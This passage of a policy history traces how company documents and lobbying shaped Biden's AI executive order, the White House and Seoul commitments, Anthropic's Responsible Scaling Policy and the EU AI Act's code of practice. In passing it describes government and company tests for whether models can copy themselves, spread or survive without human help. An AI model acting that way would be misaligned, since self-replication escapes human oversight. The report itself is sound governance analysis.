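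The paper recommended that outside experts examine models, particularly before release, with enough time and access to do it properly. Section 4.2 of the executive order relied more on the companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance for red-team tests, and companies would report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report test results only if they had already run tests on any of four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

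The order also adopted part of the first building block by telling NIST to establish guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". The guidelines did not require a model to meet a standard before release.

The order did not include licensing, which was at the strict end of the paper's third building block. Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out that the order did not require companies to get approval before deploying a model. It also did not address what would happen if the government judged a company's safety measures inadequate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), a January 2024 article by two of the paper's lead authors, called the order an "important first step" but said its reporting requirements would not be enough. Anderljung and Korinek doubted that the government had clear authority to stop the release of a dangerous model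 even if it knew about one. They still proposed a new federal regulator and a licensing regime.

The executive order required reporting but not general licensing, partly for legal reasons. An existing statute supported the reporting duty, but a general licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new law. Whether the omission helped or hurt companies is unclear. Licensing would have slowed their releases and reduced their control over them, but it could also have protected established developers from newcomers.

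Lenhart and colleagues say that industry tended to see the reporting duty as manageable, since frontier developers already did red-teaming and security reviews, and the order largely formalized that work. But industry commenters objected to the amount of sensitive technical information they would have to hand over.

### Other ways the wording could have reached the order

The July paper drew on earlier work that officials could have read for themselves. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors published "Model evaluation for extreme risks", about testing models for dangerous abilities. Anderljung and Korinek credit the July paper with introducing the term "frontier" for such models, but the July paper quotes a definition of "frontier AI" from Shevlane's. If the order's drafters relied on Shevlane's paper instead, the influence would still have come partly from a frontier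 developer.

A think tank, CNAS, made similar arguments directly to the White House, whose Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked in May 2023 for comments on national AI priorities. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) replied for CNAS on July 20, two weeks after the paper came out, in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*. Fist contributed to both documents, and this shows in their similar wording. The paper's appendix says "there is no rigorous method for reliably determining" in advance whether a planned model will have dangerous abilities, and the CNAS comment says "there does not exist a method for reliably establishing" this. Both describe compute as a guide to the "breadth and depth" of a model's capabilities, and both note that better algorithms will make it a less reliable guide.

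The CNAS comment documents that the paper's reasoning entered a White House office's files three months before the order. Some parts of the order are also closer to the comment than to the paper. Fist and colleagues warned that AI could "lower the barrier to entry for non-state actors to cause harm", and Section 4.2 of the order calls for test results on "lowering the barrier to entry" for biological weapons "by non-state actors". They also proposed that the government track data centers capable of training frontier models, which resembles the order's reporting requirement for computing clusters. But "barrier to entry" is a common expression, and the safety commitments that seven companies made at the White House that July covered some of the same risks, so those commitments are another possible source.

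The most direct account of outside drafting concerns RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. In a September 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to explain RAND's role. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting duties. Days before the order was signed, Matheny had openly said that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described a smaller contribution, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

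Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had given a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. But Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when officials had probably settled much of the order, so his recommendations could reflect a draft that RAND staff already knew about.

The letter is partisan, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of planning to censor speech. It wrongly describes Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). However, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding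 round in 2021, and in September 2023 Matheny was one of five members of the trust that helps oversee the company. These ties give reason to ask whose interests RAND's advice served, but they do not show that any company supplied its text.

RAND may also have influenced the paper. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues quote Matheny calling for a licensing system for AI tools "above a certain size with a certain level of capability". He had publicly proposed combining size and capability before the paper came out, and the order's definition also combines them. Although the idea seems to have passed from the paper to the order, it could have reached each of them separately from RAND.

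Officials and authors also knew one another's work. While serving in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher, to help with AI policy. Anderljung and colleagues cite two of Buchanan's earlier publications, one on AI-written disinformation and one on cybersecurity. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The records the newspaper obtained concern his hiring and do not cover the drafting of the order. Some of Biden's AI staff later took jobs in the AI industry, as Pirate Wires reports, though most of the senior ones went to universities and think tanks. These moves came too late to explain the order's wording.

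In such a small group of specialists, similar ideas are weak evidence of who influenced whom. The phrase about deception is stronger evidence. Someone who worked on the definition had probably read the paper or another text with the same wording. RAND's drafts might show who that was if they became public, though Politico's account ties RAND mainly to section 4 and the phrase is in section 3. Even a direct link would not mean that OpenAI or Google DeepMind had written part of the order, since any of the 24 authors could have supplied the phrase and most of them worked elsewhere.

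### Repeal, and the terms that survived

By October 30, 2024, agencies had completed every action that Biden's order required in its first year, more than 100 in all, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. An updated version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper on AI governance, notes that a later order told agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and rescind any that were inconsistent with the new policy.

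The order's vocabulary survived its revocation. NIST had already used "dual-use foundation models" in the title of 2024 guidance on secure software development, and Lenhart and colleagues found that the concept persisted in NIST guidance and Commerce Department proposals. The wording of the compute threshold survived even better. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model with 17 consecutive words from the order, from "model that was trained" to "floating-point operations". That match is far longer than any between the order and the 2023 paper, and it includes the reference to integer operations that the order's drafters added.

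At the federal level, the paper's term for this category of models has outlasted the one in Biden's order. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for developers of "frontier AI models". The term was so widely used by then that its appearance in the order is no evidence that anyone had consulted the paper.

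## Company safety pledges that governments adopted

Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but it set no rule for what they should do if a test revealed a dangerous ability. Anthropic had adopted its own such rule six weeks earlier. Within eight months, the British government had included the idea in a list of possible safety practices, and 16 companies had signed a version of it at a summit in Seoul. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was the best-known part of its policy.

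### Anthropic's policy and the nonprofit behind it

The first version of Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level set out the safeguards required for certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

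Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for a level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it might loosen these limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with government authorities.

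Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model was still about six times short of the danger level in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). It would test after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning would be tested again with some margin left before the danger level.

When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework. The policy also names the researcher Paul Christiano and "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. Any later government text that resembles Anthropic's may therefore do so because both drew on ARC Evals. But Anthropic chose its own danger levels, and its board approved changes after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company.

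### The White House commitments of July 2023

Some of the wording in Anthropic's policy came from a document the White House published two months earlier. The policy's sentence on storing model weights repeats 18 consecutive words from that document, one more than the match between Biden's order and California's SB 53. Anthropic said it was keeping to commitments it had already made.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on July 21. The companies agreed to red-team new models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.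 They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

The public knows little about the negotiations. Technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, met White House officials on May 4. OpenAI then drafted an internal memo listing policy commitments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023), published the day before the announcement. The White House also consulted other countries, O'Brien and Miller reported in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes the process as "coordinated by the White House" and reprints the full text of the commitments.

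The memo shows that a company had written down possible commitments before the government announced any. According to Bloomberg's description, OpenAI supported government licenses for developers of advanced AI and seemed willing to reveal more about the data behind its image generators. The final commitments include neither licensing nor disclosure of training data. The White House or the other six companies may have refused these measures, or OpenAI may never have proposed them for this document.

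Few phrases in the commitments can be traced to earlier company papers. The word "frontier" was already in Shevlane's May 2023 paper. The concern about "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" resembles the July 6 paper's footnote on cyberattacks, but the match is again weak. Some of the substance came from government. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* (2023), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the commitments built on earlier federal work, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Existing company practice was another source. Seamans, of New York University, thought the companies were probably already doing some of what they promised, and the text lets them add AI to their "existing bug bounty programs". Drafts of the commitments do not appear to be public.

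The White House changed the scope of the commitments that September, when eight more companies signed. In July, promises about particular models had applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company trailing OpenAI could have launched its best model yet without the promises applying to it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the new wording compared each new model with the same company's previous best.

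Neither version specified when companies should stop. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had promised to run tests without saying how the results would affect a decision to release a model. Anthropic's policy covered this two months later.

### The British paper of October 2023

In September, as Britain prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, its technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. They did so on October 27. The same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes nine kinds of safety practice and states that many companies had committed to six of them in July. The first practice on the list, "responsible capability scaling", was newer.

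The government version's name differs from Anthropic's by one word, and its structure is much the same. Under both, a company should set danger thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and prepare to pause if it reaches a threshold without them. Officials changed Anthropic's "capability thresholds" to "risk thresholds" and its containment and deployment "measures" to "mitigations". The most distinctive match is on a smaller point, the warning in both texts about "overshooting" a threshold. Both recommend a buffer so that the company is alerted early. Both also have the board approve the policy and make a named person responsible for carrying it out.

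These similarities don't prove that officials took the idea from Anthropic. In the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, officials called responsible capability scaling a new framework that several companies were "already putting into action". But the government also lists it as the first of the nine areas covered by the September request, so officials may have been using the term before Anthropic published its policy on September 19. Officials also said they had worked with companies, research institutes and civil society throughout, and ARC Evals could have influenced both texts. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" by the government's support and presented its own policy as an example.

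Officials added duties that would have given outsiders a larger role. Companies would consult governments and other affected groups on thresholds, and notify the authorities both when a model reached one and before releasing it. Officials also mentioned reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from British safety regulation. None of this was binding, and officials wrote that they were not "suggesting or mandating" any combination of practices and that companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them.

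### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At the next summit, on May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. All 16 promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025.

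The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), draws on both earlier government documents. Its definition of frontier AI shares 16 consecutive words with the British paper's. One paragraph restates all eight White House commitments in the same order, often word for word. Eight items can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The paragraph omits the White House text's references to bias, discrimination and privacy, and narrows the red-teaming commitment to "severe and novel threats".

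The commitment not to proceed is firmer than in the British paper. Companies must define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They promise, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

| Document | Danger levels | When to stop | Who chooses the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None | No rule | Nobody |
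| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, based on capabilities | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready | Anthropic, with advice from ARC Evals |
| British paper, October 2023 | Risk thresholds | Prepare to pause | Each company, in consultation with outsiders, including governments |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Do not develop or deploy if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Each company, with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" |

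The change from capabilities to risks gave companies more discretion. Anthropic's original policy judged a model by what it could do without its safety features, because thieves or users might remove them. Under the Seoul text, a company may count its safeguards when it defines a threshold. A company that believes its safeguards work well can therefore conclude that even a very capable model is below the threshold.

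Governments tried to take a larger part in setting risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop their own shared thresholds. The companies' promises did not depend on that work.

The evidence of borrowing is stronger here than for Biden's order. The documents share long passages, and the British request and the companies' replies are public. Among the drafters, Anthropic credited ARC Evals and British officials acknowledged the July commitments. The evidence is strongest for wording that passed from a government document to another government document or to a company's policy. For the idea that began with ARC Evals and Anthropic, the evidence is mostly a shared structure and a few shared terms.

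### Good practice made general, or companies overseeing themselves

On a favorable reading, governments found a good practice at one company and persuaded others to adopt it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that 11 other companies had frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026. METR (2025) found that such policies shared components including capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. It also noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju likened the commitments to the Preparedness Framework her company had adopted the year before. OpenAI thus gained government endorsement for something it already did, but some other signatories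 had new work to do. California's SB 53 later required large frontier developers to publish a framework.

Critics objected that companies were setting the terms of their own oversight. When the White House announced the companies' commitments, Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) observed that the commitments fell well short of bills then before Congress, and that opponents could cite them as a reason to delay legislation. A White House official replied that a law was still needed. The political economist Victor Menaldo told NPR (2023) that established firms could "game" such arrangements while newcomers had no say.

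Wang and colleagues tested how well companies kept the White House commitments. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Anthropic repeated the wording of that pledge in its policy, and the Seoul drafters repeated it in theirs. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a zero does not mean that a company had none. But the White House had set up no way to check, and the public could not tell which companies were careful.

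### When Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's later revisions are a harder test of whether government adoption had made the promise to stop more durable. In October 2024, Anthropic still called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out that this version widened the emergency exception. Even without an emergency, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

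The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. Protection against theft by the most capable states became one of those recommendations.

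Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor. They also noted that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold under the old arrangement, because reaching one could trigger an expensive pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise preferred an open reversal to a silent one. A commenter in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time.

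Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, but they did little to prevent the change. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains its reasons publicly, which Anthropic did. That allowance arguably covers even the promise not to develop or deploy. Each company defines its own thresholds, so it can also redefine them, and no outside body is responsible for judging whether it has gone too far. The critics' reading therefore fits better on the question of when to stop. The favorable reading fits better on disclosure, since companies now publish more than they did in 2023 and Anthropic's revision added to the total. A company can also abandon a voluntary policy more easily than a legal duty. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its obligations under laws such as SB 53, and revising the voluntary policy does not change those obligations.

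Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's reversal as an excuse to weaken their own promises without matching its new reports. They also argued that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's own policy also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Neither the British paper nor the Seoul commitments gave anyone that power.

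## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the safety pledges that companies sign by choice. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the White House pledges. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in fields such as hiring and education, and added no rules for most other AI. Because it sorted AI by use, it did not make clear how the rules applied to a model that people could use for almost anything. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all tried to influence how legislators filled that gap.

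### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the draft law. TIME published the paper in June 2023. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) compared it with the version of the Act that the European Parliament had just approved.

OpenAI wrote of its main language model at the time, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that people could use it in high-risk ways. On this view, a firm that used GPT-3 to rank job applicants would have to meet the Act's requirements for traceability and human oversight, but OpenAI would not have to meet them merely for supplying the model.

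OpenAI also made narrower requests in the white paper. Legislators were considering an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI wanted them to drop it because it might cover all the company's models. Another part of the draft required companies to label AI-generated content and tell people when they were dealing with an AI, and OpenAI thought that was enough. It also wanted exceptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check. It asked that developers be free to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a new official assessment.

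Parliament's June 2023 text met several of these requests. It did not include the amendment on authentic-looking content or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It also exempted systems that merely help people make decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

That text was only Parliament's negotiating position, but the law the EU adopted in 2024 has a similar exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in a high-risk field escapes the strict requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Preparatory tasks are one of the law's examples. Developers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, but must register the exempt ones in an EU database. (Industry groups later tried to remove the registration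 duty.)

Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request. The records show that OpenAI's requests reached officials, but not that officials acted because of them. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that build general-purpose systems. This argument also fitted the Commission's own decision to regulate AI by use. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes years of pressure on the Act from US technology companies.

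Comparing the texts gives little evidence of OpenAI's influence here. The clearest match between OpenAI's requests and Parliament's text is the deleted amendment, which leaves no borrowed wording to trace. The texts also share the idea of the exemption, but other companies had reasons to want it too.

### The dispute over foundation models

ChatGPT's success made general-purpose models the most disputed part of the Act. Parliament's text created a separate category for foundation models, whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it supported the new category, which carried fewer duties than the high-risk one. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), technology companies had disproportionate access to officials that year, often at the highest levels.

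Parliament still had to agree on a text with the member states in the Council. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing fixed legal duties for foundation models. The paper argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, reported that the three governments wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. They called this "mandatory self-regulation", though The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the rules would bind only companies that signed up. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model.

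OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, but the governments also had reasons of their own. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both companies pressed for lighter rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that the two start-ups lobbied alongside the large American companies. The evidence that the companies shaped the joint paper consists of contact, motive and a shared idea, but not shared wording, and a government might have wanted to protect a national champion without any prompting.

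The three governments' opposition stalled the negotiations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). On November 28, a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act without rules for foundation models would be a historic failure. Negotiators reached a compromise in December after a session of about 36 hours.

Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model does not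 pose such a risk.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. GPT-4 was already above it, according to a leaked estimate of the model's training compute. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released only much smaller models by then, so the threshold probably spared them the heavier duties at first. They benefited, but that is weak evidence that they chose the number, because anyone who wanted to cover GPT-4 and few other models could have settled on it.

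Industry won part of what it wanted. The Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The Commission also could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, a year after their duties began, which is close to the three governments' idea of no penalties at first. But unlike "mandatory self-regulation", the Act imposes legal duties on developers whether or not they sign a code, and it allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

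### Who drafted the Code of Practice

Work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text, and about 1,000 people took part. Companies had more contact with these experts than other participants did, although they had no formal drafting role.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, argues that developers of general-purpose models had privileged access to the code's chairs through their own workshops. Of the roughly 30 organizations reportedly invited to the workshops, 15 were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organizations, such as rights groups, publishers, universities and smaller businesses, could attend only the working group meetings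 and large plenary sessions.

In those meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Sources told the investigators that organizers had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to one participant, organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

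The investigators also found business ties between model developers and the three outside firms that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the Centre for European Policy Studies counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said these firms organized meetings and summarized written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a problem for democratic reasons.

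Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did in number, but not in access to the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued more sympathetically that the Commission had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given developers direct access in return. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

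The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published in April 2025. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that in June the investigators complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had still not responded to their concerns about conflicts of interest. The chairs had answered indirectly in March, in their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), where they invited written feedback from all working group participants and plenary observers and pointed to a website meant to make the text easier to follow. Everyone could therefore comment, but this answer does not address the separate workshops.

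Later that June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

### What changed between the drafts

The chairs published successive drafts, so outsiders can see what changed after companies objected. Companies attacked the second draft, published in December 2024, in public and in papers they sent to national governments. One such paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Three provisions changed as follows.

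| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" | Not one of the four risks that developers must always assess |
| Training data from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No specific measure |
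| Copyright infringement by users and models | Prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts to mitigate" the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards against infringing output, and a ban on infringing uses in the developer's terms |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence that companies influenced the Code. In papers they sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft both asked for the risk of discrimination to become optional, while rights groups were asking for stronger protections. The chairs made it optional in the next draft. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the two companies worded the request identically, so one had probably copied the other or both had used a trade association's text.

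But the chairs may have found the companies' legal argument convincing. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The final Code still tells developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but it leaves them more room to decide which of those risks matter.

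Copyright was the most sensitive subject in the talks. A paper from the employers' federation BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter. Google and Microsoft objected that the second draft would make them prove they had complied with the law. The third draft contained concessions on several points, but the final Code was firmer on infringing output. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts five copyright measures in the Code, including a commitment to respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting data online.

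Developers also had to accept outside testing, which some had resisted. Under the final Code's safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models write a safety framework, as many had already promised to do, and generally have independent evaluators test their models. A company can skip the independent testing if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

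Companies could bargain over the Code because nobody had to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the big developers, so officials wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' lobbying.

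The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025, about two months late. A day later, Meta, Google and OpenAI were undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft then signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, even though it was one of the companies that had pushed hardest for the concessions.

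### The Digital Omnibus

Businesses had also been asking the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act itself. In July 2025 the Commission said it would not delay enforcement for the time being, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities they needed. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the rules required.

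Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (January 2026) matched the proposal with industry requests, many of them made in the Commission's consultation. The requests came from companies and from trade associations that represent large technology firms, including DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and CCIA. Parliament and the Council later changed the proposal, so the final law can also be compared with the requests.

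| Subject | Industry request | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that developers judge exempt from the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope: abolish mandatory registration. Dot Europe: no registration for exempt systems | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Start of the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards appear. CCIA: at least 12 months after standards, codes or guidance appear. Meta: pause the Act | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028 | December 2, 2027, for most uses; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
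| Sensitive personal data used to find and correct bias | Google: allow this for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allowed for all where "necessary" | Allowed for all where "strictly necessary", with safeguards |

The Commission's proposal closely followed Dot Europe's registration request. It would have removed the safeguard attached to the exemption for minor uses, an exemption of the kind OpenAI had sought in 2022. A company could then have decided that its system was exempt without leaving any public record. Dot Europe asked for this particular change in the consultation before the Commission proposed it, which is stronger evidence of influence than their shared wording. Dot Europe's request and the official texts all use the phrase "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" because they were quoting Article 6(3). Legislators kept the registration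 requirement in the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and called registration "crucial" for public accountability.

The Commission adopted the trade associations' proposal to start the countdown to the high-risk rules when support for compliance became available, but it added final deadlines. Parliament and the Council removed the countdown and turned those deadlines into fixed dates. Companies thus gained a guaranteed delay of 16 months for most high-risk uses and a year for AI in regulated products, but lost the chance of a longer one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. Under DigitalEurope's formula, any standard published after December 2, 2026, would have delayed the rules it supports beyond the date now in the law.

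The 2024 Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". The Commission later proposed extending this permission to other AI, as Google had asked, and dropping the word "strictly". Legislators kept the extension but restored "strictly".

Others besides industry groups asked for simpler rules. The Commission received 513 responses to its final call for evidence and held a separate consultation for small businesses. It reported broad support for making some digital rules simpler to apply, but less agreement on specific measures. The two campaign groups compared the proposal only with industry papers, so they could not show whether other respondents had asked for the same things. The Commission's reasoning is harder to check because it published no impact assessment comparing alternatives,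 on the grounds that the changes were technical.

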